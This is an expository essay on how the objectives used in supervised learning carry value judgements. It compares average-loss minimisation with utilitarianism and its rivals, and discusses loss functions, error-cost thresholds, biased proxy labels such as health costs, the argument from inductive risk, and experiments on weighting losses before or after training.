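# The Values Built into Machine Learning Objectives, and the Alternatives to Minimising Average Loss

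## Learning objectives and utilitarianism in outline

In supervised learning, a computer derives a rule for making predictions from past cases with known outcomes. Organisations use such rules to help decide who gets a loan, who receives a diagnosis and how long a prison sentence should be. The rule chosen is usually the one with the smallest average error. When the rule sets the compression of a video stream, this is an engineering choice that hardly anyone would call a moral position. When the predictions concern people, averaging also determines how much an error about one person counts against an error about another. Philosophers have long argued about whether to add up gains and losses across different people, and utilitarianism is the best-known theory in favour of doing so.

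### How supervised learning picks a model

A lender, for example, might have records of past loans that list each borrower's features (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label, which is whether the borrower repaid. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that chooses the objective and uses the predictions. The loan applicants are the decision subjects, the people the model makes predictions about.

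The lender's engineers first choose a class of models, which is a set of candidate rules for turning features into a prediction. One simple class contains every rule that multiplies each feature by some weight, adds up the results and predicts repayment if the total passes a threshold. Each setting of the weights is a different model. The engineers also need a loss function, which assigns a number to each pair of prediction and true outcome, with higher numbers for worse errors. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities such as house prices, a common choice is the squared difference, under which an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1.

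Write $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the label, $h$ for a model from the class $\mathcal{H}$ and $L$ for the loss function. The expected risk of a model is its mean loss over the whole population from which cases come:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(h(X), Y)\,]$$

Nobody knows the distribution of the whole population, so nobody can compute this number. What the lender has is a sample of $n$ past cases, and on those it can compute the empirical risk:

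$$\hat{R}_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest $\hat{R}_n$. If a model is wrong about 85 borrowers in 1,000, its empirical risk under the zero-one loss is 0.085. "Average loss" covers both the mean over the data and the mean over the population. Engineers often add a term that penalises complicated models, because a very flexible class can fit the quirks of a small sample and then do badly on new cases.

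These formulas involve two separate choices, one of which is the loss function. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that the loss function normally measures an abstract discrepancy between predicted and true values, which may have little to do with the harm a mistake does to people. He adds that in lending, the typical loss function also reflects the lender's point of view, because the lender wants to approve only applicants who are likely to repay, while applicants want approval whether or not they are likely to repay.

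The other choice is the aggregation rule, which turns the losses of many people into the single number that the computer minimises. Here the rule is the mean. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, stress that the mean is only one property of a distribution of losses. With the same loss function and class of models, one could instead minimise the median, penalise the variance, or look at the worst cases. They see no reason to stop at the mean other than technical convenience and historical precedent.

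### How expected loss became the standard

Averaging over possible outcomes long predates machine learning. In letters of the early eighteenth century, the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer described the expectation of a gamble as the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They also knew of a problem with it, the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads and pays the player $2^k$ ducats if that takes $k$ tosses. The expected payout is $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$, which is infinite, yet it seems irrational to stake a large sum on the game. Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to average the logarithm of the payout instead. Later theorists of rational choice mostly did the same, keeping the average but changing the quantity being averaged. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this practice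 a foundation by proving that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms must rank those gambles by expected utility. Their theorem applies to a single agent's gambles and does not specify how to weigh one person's loss against another's.

The statistician Abraham Wald brought this way of thinking into statistics. According to Holland and Tanabe, statisticians before him tended to regard inference as a rather mechanical summary of data. From 1939, Wald treated it as a decision in which some errors could matter more than others. He introduced a "weight function", now called a loss function, to express how much each error mattered, and called its expected value "risk".

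The standard example in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) is a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after testing a small sample. The buyer would prefer to reject the lot if the proportion of defective items is above some level, but inspecting every item costs too much. An average suits this problem very well because the goods have no interests at stake. The book nevertheless treats both "Bayes" solutions, which minimise an average of the risk over the possible states of the world, and "minimax" solutions, which minimise the largest risk in any of those states.

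Ronald Fisher opposed the programme and attacked Wald and others in print in 1955. Neyman (1956) replied on Wald's behalf and also traced the loss function back to Laplace and Gauss.

Machine learning reached expected loss by a slightly different road. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early learning algorithm for sorting cases into two classes. A proof of 1962 established that whenever a straight boundary separates the two classes in the training data, the algorithm will find one and make no errors on those data. That left open how it would do on new cases. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published results on how far the observed frequency of errors can stray from the true probability, across a whole class of models at once. The use of such results is easiest to see in a short inequality. Let $\hat{h}$ be the model with the lowest empirical risk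 and $h^*$ the model with the lowest expected risk. Then

$$R(\hat{h}) - R(h^*) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\hat{R}_n(h) - R(h)\right|$$

The right-hand side is twice the largest gap between sample and population loss for any model in the class. The factor of two arises because the sample may understate the loss of $\hat{h}$ by at most one such gap and overstate the loss of $h^*$ by at most another. If the gap shrinks as the data grow, choosing a model by its sample loss becomes almost as good as choosing by its population loss.

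This is a strong practical argument for empirical risk minimisation when the training cases are an independent random sample from the population on which the deployer will use the model. Leslie Valiant introduced computer scientists to a closely related standard in 1984, and David Haussler's model of learning broadened their focus from misclassification to the expected value of any loss. Holland and Tanabe reviewed the field's main textbooks and found that nearly all the theoretical ones centre on expected loss. But the theorems concern how to achieve a low average loss from limited data, taking that goal as given, and they hold equally well whether the data points represent people or objects.

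### Utilitarianism and its rivals

Utilitarianism is the moral theory, associated above all with Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, on which the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare. Welfare means how well a person's life goes; utilitarians have understood it variously as pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, and economists usually speak of utility. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, put the theory into the notation of computer science. Slightly simplified, it is

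$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{e} w_e(s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the state of the world that follows from act $a$, and $w_e$ is the welfare of individual $e$ in that state. The likeness to empirical risk minimisation is hard to miss, as both formulas optimise a sum with one equally weighted term per individual. Whether the likeness goes any deeper depends on whether loss tracks welfare.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen split utilitarianism into three claims, which *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) sets out together. Consequentialism is the claim that we should choose acts only by the states of affairs they bring about. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the people in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that we should compare states of affairs by adding up everyone's welfare in each. One can hold any of these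 claims without the others. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, for instance, Sen criticised the parts of utilitarianism that do not come from consequentialism.

Sen and Williams describe the three claims as successive ways of discarding information. A society of $n$ people contains many facts about who did what to whom, who promised what and who owns what. Welfarism reduces them all to $n$ numbers. Sum-ranking adds these into one number, which discards the individuals' identities and how the total was distributed. Consequentialism then evaluates every act, rule and institution by that number. Sen and Williams say that persons count in this scheme about as much as individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

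Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gives an example in which maximising total utility leads to unequal shares. A fixed sum of money is to be divided between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", and the disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income. The total is highest when the last pound produces as much utility for one as for the other, so the wizard must get the larger share. The disabled person then has less money and also gets less utility from any given amount of it. Maximising the total can also require equal shares, if everyone gets the same utility from money and each extra pound brings a little less than the one before. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the equality depends on the assumption that people are alike in this way.

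The main alternatives to utilitarianism each reject some part of it. Prioritarians still add up benefits across people, but they give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is, so a small benefit to someone badly off can outweigh a larger one to someone comfortable.

John Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Economists often restate it as a rule for raising the lowest utility, but Sen notes that Rawls measured advantage in primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims.

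Defenders of rights hold that individuals have claims that a larger total benefit to others does not override. Card and Smith represent such theories as constraints that rule out some actions before anyone looks for the best one.

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, not reducible to one. Sen and Williams allow that such values may be incommensurable to various degrees, and put the burden of proof on those who think a rational person must make every decision by a single criterion.

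### Four models for a thousand people

We can compare these views with average loss using an invented example. A deployer will use a model to make a prediction about each of 1,000 people, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Its engineers have trained four candidate models.

| Model | Majority error rate (900 people) | Minority error rate (100 people) | People with a wrong prediction | Average error |
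|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 45 + 40 = 85 | 8.5% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 90 + 15 = 105 | 10.5% |
| C | 14% | 14% | 126 + 14 = 140 | 14% |
| D | 16% | 16% | 144 + 16 = 160 | 16% |

Minimising average loss selects A. Compared with B, model A makes 45 fewer errors on the majority and 25 more on the minority, which is 20 fewer overall. Under A, a member of the minority is also eight times as likely as a member of the majority to get a wrong prediction. Moving from B to C adds 36 errors for the majority and removes one for the minority. C and D each have equal error rates for the two groups, but both groups do worse under D, so C Pareto-dominates D, meaning that C is better for some and worse for no one.

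The figure of 8.5% is accurate, and under the zero-one loss it is in one sense complete. Holland and Tanabe observe that when a loss can only be 0 or 1, its mean fully determines its distribution, so 8.5% fully describes the loss under A for a person drawn at random from the thousand. This may be part of why the mean seemed a harmless summary in the early theory of classification. The figure leaves out which people bear the errors, and we can see that only by dividing the population into groups.

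With $m$ as the minority's share of the population, the average error of any model is

$$(1-m) \times \text{majority rate} + m \times \text{minority rate}$$

Here $m$ is 0.1. If $m$ rises, the ranking changes, even though every error rate in the table stays the same. A and B tie when $m$ is one-sixth. Above that, B has the lowest average until $m$ reaches four-fifths, and beyond that C does. So A ranks first partly because the minority is so small. The formula also works if $m is a weight that somebody has chosen, regardless of the minority's size. A, B and C are each best under some weight, but D never is.

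This is a simple case of a general result. Wald's 1947 paper *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* proved under weak conditions that for any decision procedure there is another that minimises some weighted average of the risks and does at least as well in every possible state of the world. Wald's weights were probabilities of states of the world, and here they belong to groups of people, but the arithmetic is similar. So a deployer who reports having minimised an average has ruled out very little beyond D. The substantive decision, which has an obvious appeal, was to count each person's error equally.

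The table uses group error rates as a stand-in for harm to people, which treats every wrong prediction as equally damaging. In practice, a wrongful refusal might ruin one applicant and only annoy another, and a wrongful approval might be welcome at first but disastrous later. The table also hides differences within each group, since some members of a minority with a 40% error rate may be far more likely than others to get a wrong prediction. Even without these complications, a deployer who picks A accepts 25 more wrong predictions in the minority in exchange for 45 fewer in the majority. Which value judgements does that choice contain, and what would justify choosing another model?

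## Deciding what counts as an error and what it costs

The comparison of models A to D used the zero-one loss, and a different loss function can lead to a different model. Someone has to choose a loss function before calculating an average loss, and that choice determines what quantity the model estimates and how much worse one kind of mistake is than another.

### What each standard loss estimates

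Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days its newly admitted patients will stay. Five patients have identical records, so any model must make the same prediction for all five. They stay for 1, 1, 3, 5 and 40 days. The table gives the average loss of three predictions under squared loss, zero-one loss and absolute loss (the size of the gap between prediction and outcome).

| Prediction for all five patients | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average zero-one loss |
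|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (the commonest stay) | 308.2 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 days (the median) | 276.2 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 days (the mean) | 227.2 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The lowest figure in each column is in a different row, and this is no accident of the numbers. For squared loss, write $c$ for the prediction and $\bar{y}$ for the mean outcome. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-c)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; (\bar{y}-c)^2$$

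The first term on the right is the same whatever the hospital predicts, and the other is smallest when $c$ equals the mean. With absolute loss, raising the prediction slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it. Raising it therefore reduces the average loss as long as more outcomes lie above it than below, so the best prediction is the median. The average zero-one loss is the share of outcomes that differ from the prediction, so the best prediction is the most common outcome. When the outcome is a class, such as repaying or defaulting, that means predicting the most likely class for a person with those features.

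Which of these numbers the hospital should use depends on the purpose. The five patients need 50 bed-days between them, so a manager who reserves 10 days for each will have exactly enough, while one who reserves 3 days for each will have only 15. But a patient who asks how long to expect to stay would do better to hear "about three days", since four of the five go home well before the tenth day. If the last patient had stayed for 90 days instead of 40, the mean would have doubled to 20, but the median and the most common stay would not have changed. The length of the longest stay therefore strongly affects the prediction under squared loss but has no effect under absolute loss.

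All three losses also penalise an overestimate as much as an underestimate of the same size. If each day a patient lacked a bed did nine times as much harm as a day with an empty bed, the best prediction for all five patients would be 40 days. Each extra day in the prediction, up to 40, would add at most four empty bed-days for the patients with shorter stays, and it would prevent a day's shortage that does as much harm as nine empty bed-days.

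### The costs of the two kinds of mistake

When there are only two classes, there are only two ways to be wrong. In screening for a disease, a false positive is a healthy patient whom the model flags as ill, and a false negative is an ill patient whom it misses. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient with certain features has the disease, let $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ be the costs of the two mistakes, and assume that correct predictions cost nothing. Flagging the patient is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Not flagging the patient has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper option when

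$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold $t$ is 0.5, and the rule is again to predict the most likely class. If a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, $t$ is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so a patient with a 20% chance of having the disease should have a follow-up test. Counting a false positive as 1, flagging this patient has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and not flagging has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The hospital will make more mistakes with the lower threshold, because most of the extra patients it flags are healthy, but it will do less harm given these costs.

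The threshold $t$ depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Any choice of $t$ also implies a ratio, in which a false negative costs $(1-t)/t$ times as much as a false positive. A deployer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 without thinking about costs is in effect treating the two errors as equally costly.

Unequal error costs can change the ranking of models A and B, even when the minority gets no extra weight. Suppose A's 85 errors are 25 false positives and 60 false negatives, while B's 105 are 85 false positives and 20 false negatives. If a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, A's total cost is 25 + 9 × 60 = 565 and B's is 85 + 9 × 20 = 265. B has the lower total cost whenever a false negative costs more than one and a half times as much as a false positive.

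Accuracy is the poorest guide to the cost of a model's errors when the condition is rare. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that a model can miss every case by classifying all patients as free of cancer and still be very accurate, because so few patients have cancer. Missing a cancer may delay treatment of a life-threatening illness, while a false alarm leads to further checks, so modellers assign false negatives a much higher cost.

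The right costs are less obvious when the deployer and the decision subject want different things. Karaca's main example is a bank that classifies applicants for credit as low-risk or high-risk. A bank that values financial risk-taking more than security will treat rejecting a good customer as the worse mistake, while a cautious bank will be more concerned about accepting a bad one. Karaca takes both costs from the bank's "inductive risk profile", meaning how much risk of error the model's intended users can tolerate. Applicants are not users in this sense, so their losses count only if the bank chooses to care about them.

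Suppose, using invented figures, that a default costs the bank £9,000 and that refusing someone who would have repaid costs it £1,000 in lost profit. The bank should then approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above 9,000/10,000, or 0.9. For one applicant, a loan she cannot repay would cost £3,000 in charges and a damaged credit record, while a wrongful refusal would cost her £6,000 because she needs a car to take up a job. On her costs, the threshold is one-third. If she has an 80% chance of repaying, she would be refused on the bank's costs but approved on her own. Adding the two sets of costs gives a threshold of about 0.63, so she would get the loan, but this assumes that a pound lost by a bank matters as much as a pound lost by an applicant.

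### The choice of label

A model can minimise its loss perfectly and still pick out the wrong people if the label it predicts is a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the best-known case, a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

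The researchers obtained the tool's risk scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit them. The researchers then compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were by counting the active chronic conditions in their medical records.

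Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, correcting this would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool was built to predict the cost of a patient's care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one. A model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would have reproduced this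 difference in spending, so neither switching from squared loss to absolute loss nor improving the predictions would have solved the problem.

The tool's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and using cost to do so seems to have been a factual mistake, because cost turned out to be a bad measure of need. But the choice of purpose also depended on values. An insurer that wanted to cut its spending would have a good reason to predict costs. Someone who wanted the programme to improve health as much as possible would try to predict how much each patient would gain from it, which may differ from how ill the patient is. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Even a count of chronic conditions involves a judgement, because it treats high blood pressure and heart failure as equal amounts of need.

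Tools that predict reoffending have a similar problem. Nobody has a full record of who commits further crimes, so developers use records of who gets arrested again. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (Johnson, 2024) discusses one attempt to build a fairer tool. Its designers acknowledged that rearrest is an imperfect substitute for crime and that rearrest data are systematically biased against Black people.

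### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were arguing about the costs of error well before they took an interest in machine learning. In 1953 Richard Rudner published what they now call the argument from inductive risk, after a term that Carl Hempel introduced later. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one draws a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The argument runs as follows:

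1. Scientists, in their capacity as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one may be mistaken.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have judged the evidence to be strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make ethical judgements in their capacity as scientists.

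Johnson illustrates this with an updated version of Rudner's example. Engineers should want much better evidence that a buckle works if it is for a seat belt than if it is for trousers. Similarly, 70% accuracy in recognising human shapes would be tolerable in a program that switches on office lights, but disastrous in one that stops a self-driving car in front of pedestrians. The threshold $t$ expresses this idea as a number, the probability a prediction must reach before one acts on it.

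In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to the data, methods and interpretations that scientists have to accept, because mistakes in these can also have consequences outside science. In machine learning, a doctor who labels an ambiguous scan as healthy for the training data takes this kind of risk well before there is a model to evaluate. Richard Jeffrey had replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all and should only report how probable they are.

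Karaca applies the argument to building classifiers. The training data do not determine a unique model, because modellers also have to choose a class of models, a learning algorithm and the costs of the two kinds of error. Different costs will produce different models from the same data. Neither the data nor any other purely epistemic consideration (one to do with truth and knowledge) determines which costs are right, so modellers must judge how bad each kind of error is in light of what the model's users value.

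Choosing between finished models requires a similar judgement. One model may find more of the patients who are ill, while another raises fewer false alarms, and which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Karaca seems right that comparing a model's predictions with the labels in the test data is a matter of fact, whatever one thinks of the labels, and that only whether the result is good enough for a particular use is a normative question. Karaca also claims that the choice of performance measure rests on purely epistemic grounds, which is harder to accept. The reason given for preferring other measures to accuracy is that accuracy ignores differences in how serious errors are, and on Karaca's own account those differences express values. One of the alternatives, the F1 score, averages the proportion of flagged patients who are ill and the proportion of ill patients whom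 the model flags, and treating the two as equal is a judgement about their importance.

Karaca's emphasis on the limits of the data is also slightly misleading, because the case for saying that error costs express values does not depend on a shortage of data. A hospital with unlimited records might know the exact probability of disease for every combination of features, but it still could not tell for certain from a patient's features whether she was ill. It would have to choose a threshold probability above which to test her further rather than send her home.

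Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues more broadly that designing a tool to estimate how likely people are to reoffend requires people to make trade-offs that reflect their values. These trade-offs often have significant effects on people's lives, and the effects sometimes differ between groups. His main legal example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential court decision about the use of proprietary prediction tools in criminal sentencing. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, lists the stages at which Biddle finds such choices. Developers first decide how to frame the problem and which data to use. Later, they decide how far to trade accuracy for an explainable model, which conception of fairness to adopt, what form the output should take and how much to disclose about the tool.

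The costs of error are especially hard to set in criminal justice because they fall on different people. A defendant wrongly classed as high-risk may spend longer in prison, while one wrongly classed as low-risk may go on to commit a crime against someone else. Setting a ratio between the two costs therefore means weighing harm to defendants against harm to possible victims. It may also be wrong to use the same cost for every false positive. Johnson argues that wrongly labelling Black defendants as high-risk can do them additional harm, because the American criminal justice system already burdens Black people disproportionately.

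### Whether values reach every part of an algorithm

The argument so far has been that certain choices, such as which error costs and labels to use, involve value judgements. Johnson thinks the point goes much deeper, and that even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not design a value-free algorithm for making real decisions about people.

Johnson starts from the underdetermination of theory by evidence, which means that any finite set of data is compatible with more than one conclusion. To draw a conclusion, a scientist or a learning algorithm must rely on assumptions that do not come from the data, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Johnson calls these assumptions "canons of inductive inference". Defenders of value-free science accept that such canons are necessary but want to admit only epistemic ones. The usual list, from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy,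 consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

Johnson replies, drawing on Helen Longino's work in feminist philosophy of science, that nobody can separate epistemic values cleanly from social ones. One of her two arguments concerns how engineers justify their choices. Engineers might choose one type of model over another because it is simpler. If asked why simplicity should matter here, they will probably have to appeal to the program's purpose and the context in which people will use it, and those depend on social and political facts.

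She also argues that apparently neutral values take on social content from their surroundings. In 1992 the American regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for the average difference in their metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson thinks researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of body in it, and that this body was male because their society treated men as the standard case. She regards loss functions as another example. A loss function should approximate the real losses from a wrong prediction, and there are many ways to measure those losses, each of which depends on what people value.

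The loss function example is convincing, but the Ambien example is less so. The assumption that men and women metabolise the drug alike was false, and better science would have exposed it. Sexism may well explain why nobody checked, but one can criticise the trials for inaccuracy alone, so it is hard to see why accuracy should really be a social value.

Sterkenburg's reply, in a preliminary version dated December 2025, develops a more general form of this worry. He agrees with Johnson that algorithms are value-laden, but thinks some arguments from underdetermination are too quick. He divides a learning algorithm into a general rule, such as empirical risk minimisation, and the problem-specific assumptions that engineers build into the class of models. The general rule is justified epistemically by the line of results that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began.

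The choice of class can also have epistemic reasons behind it. No-free-lunch theorems imply that every learning algorithm does badly under some possible distribution of the data, so engineers have to assume something about their problem. Ravit Dotan has argued from such theorems that engineers must rely on non-epistemic values to choose these assumptions. Sterkenburg answers that they can rely instead on beliefs about the problem at hand, which they hold because they think them true. He adds that if nothing ultimately justifies those beliefs, ethical values will not justify them either.

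He tests this on a program for reading handwritten postcodes that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. They designed its neural network around what they knew about shapes, for instance that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. This belief about images helped the program generalise from a limited number of examples, and it would be odd to call it a social value. They also had to make choices that no knowledge of handwriting could settle. The zero-one loss would have been the natural way to count misread digits, but their training method needed a loss with well-behaved derivatives, so they used mean squared error.

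Sterkenburg concludes that engineers inevitably make non-epistemic judgements when they turn theory into a working program, including when they choose a loss function. He adds in a footnote that this includes the zero-one loss, which Karaca had treated as merely serving predictive accuracy. He leaves open whether mathematical convenience is a value in the same sense as fairness. He also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument of this kind. The engineers' reasons may matter less to the people affected than the result does. A hospital that chose squared loss because it is easy to differentiate would still tell all five patients to expect a stay of ten days.

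## Training a model first and applying values afterwards

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be strong enough for a vet treating animals but too weak for a doctor treating children, so no single verdict would suit both. On Jeffrey's view, the scientist should tell them the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each weigh the consequences of being wrong.

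Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and could be wrong about that too. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. This reply may work for a person forming an opinion, but it works less well for a learning algorithm, whose probabilities are calculated using a label, features, a class of models and a loss function that somebody chose.

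### From a probability to a decision

The machine learning version of Jeffrey's proposal has two stages. A hospital first trains a model to estimate the probability that a patient is ill. A separate decision rule, such as the threshold $t$, then turns that estimate into an action. A clinic that considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm can use the same model as one that considers them equally bad. If either clinic later weighs these errors differently, it only has to change the threshold.

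This works only if training rewards accurate probabilities. Statisticians call a loss function strictly proper if the prediction with the lowest expected loss is always the true probability. The commonest example is the log loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose 20% of the patients with certain features are ill. If the model's estimate for them is $p$, its expected log loss is

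$$-0.2\log p \;-\; 0.8\log(1-p)$$

If an event has a 20% chance of happening, the expected log loss from predicting a probability $p$ is $-0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p)$. The slope of this expression is $-0.2/p + 0.8/(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = 0.2$. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises the expected loss. The zero-one loss is not, because it is the same for every estimate below one-half, so a model trained on it need not distinguish a 2% risk from a 40% risk.

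A decision maker also wants the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients with an estimate of 20% turn out to be ill. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits of perfect calibration for decision makers who take the estimates at face value, whatever their loss function. There are "no surprises", because their average loss is what they expected, and "no regrets", because no other way of turning the estimates into actions would have done better on average. The paper also proves that some common methods for recalibrating a finished model come close to the best adjustment of a certain kind (for instance, one that never reverses the order of two estimates) for every proper loss at once.

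Calibration is still a weak requirement. If 10% of patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance of being ill is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to test.

### An experiment with weighted training

Many engineers weight the training loss by how bad each kind of error is. An engineer who already knows that a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm might see no reason to wait until after training to use that ratio. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weighting the loss this way gives better results by the engineer's own standard.

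They compared two procedures. In weighted training, the loss on an image from the important class counts 99 times as much as the loss on any other image. In "ex post weighting", every image counts equally during training and a formula adjusts the probabilities afterwards. If $q_y$ is the estimated probability of class $y$ and $w_y$ is its weight, the adjusted figure is

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\, q_y}{\sum_k w_k\, q_k}$$

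With two classes weighted 99 to 1, a 1% chance of pneumonia becomes 50% and a 20% chance becomes about 96%. Choosing the class with the higher adjusted probability therefore flags every patient whose original probability is above 1%, which is the threshold $t$ for costs in that ratio.

Their main test used 91,324 chest X-rays. A program had labelled each one with either a single disease or "no finding". The model was a 121-layer neural network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. In separate experiments, the researchers gave the extra weight to pneumonia (0.3% of the training images), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart, 1.2%), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, 2.4%) and infiltration (10.5%). In a fifth, they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency.

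For the other application, they further trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. Here they gave the extra weight to the hardest class in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran every procedure five times to separate real differences from the randomness of training.

The table gives averages over five runs. Weighted training is designed to minimise weighted loss. Classification utility credits each correct classification in proportion to the weight of the true class, so it measures the quality of the final decisions.

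| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
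| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in all seven rows, even though weighted training is designed to minimise that loss directly. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five ex post runs beat the best run of weighted training. The differences in utility are much smaller, and for two of the diseases the utilities are equal to three decimal places. A hospital that cares only about the final decisions would have gained something from ex post weighting on pneumonia and almost nothing on cardiomegaly. The values still had to be applied at some stage. Without adjustment, the pneumonia model's unweighted predictions did worse on the weighted loss than weighted training did.

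### Incentives to choose and incentives to learn

Autor and colleagues explain the result with an economic model in which a classifier must learn something about an image and then choose a class given what it has learned. They use "incentive" to mean how much the loss falls when the classifier does a task better. Weights of 99 to 1 give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn, because they push most predictions so close to certainty that better information hardly changes them.

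For example, suppose a model cannot tell the patients in some group apart, and half of them have pneumonia. With further training, it could divide them into two halves with risks of 20% and 80%. Under the ordinary log loss, this split cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50, a fall of 28%. Under weights of 99 to 1, the best predictions for the two halves are 96.1% and 99.7%, compared with 99% before the split, and the average loss falls by only 15%. Training follows the slope of the loss downhill, so a flatter slope provides a weaker signal for learning to separate the two halves.

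The researchers acknowledge that the effect reverses for extreme probabilities, where the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive to learn. This may matter for pneumonia, since only 0.3% of the training images had that label, so the right probability for many images must have been close to zero. The experiments measured how well the finished models did but not the incentive itself, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

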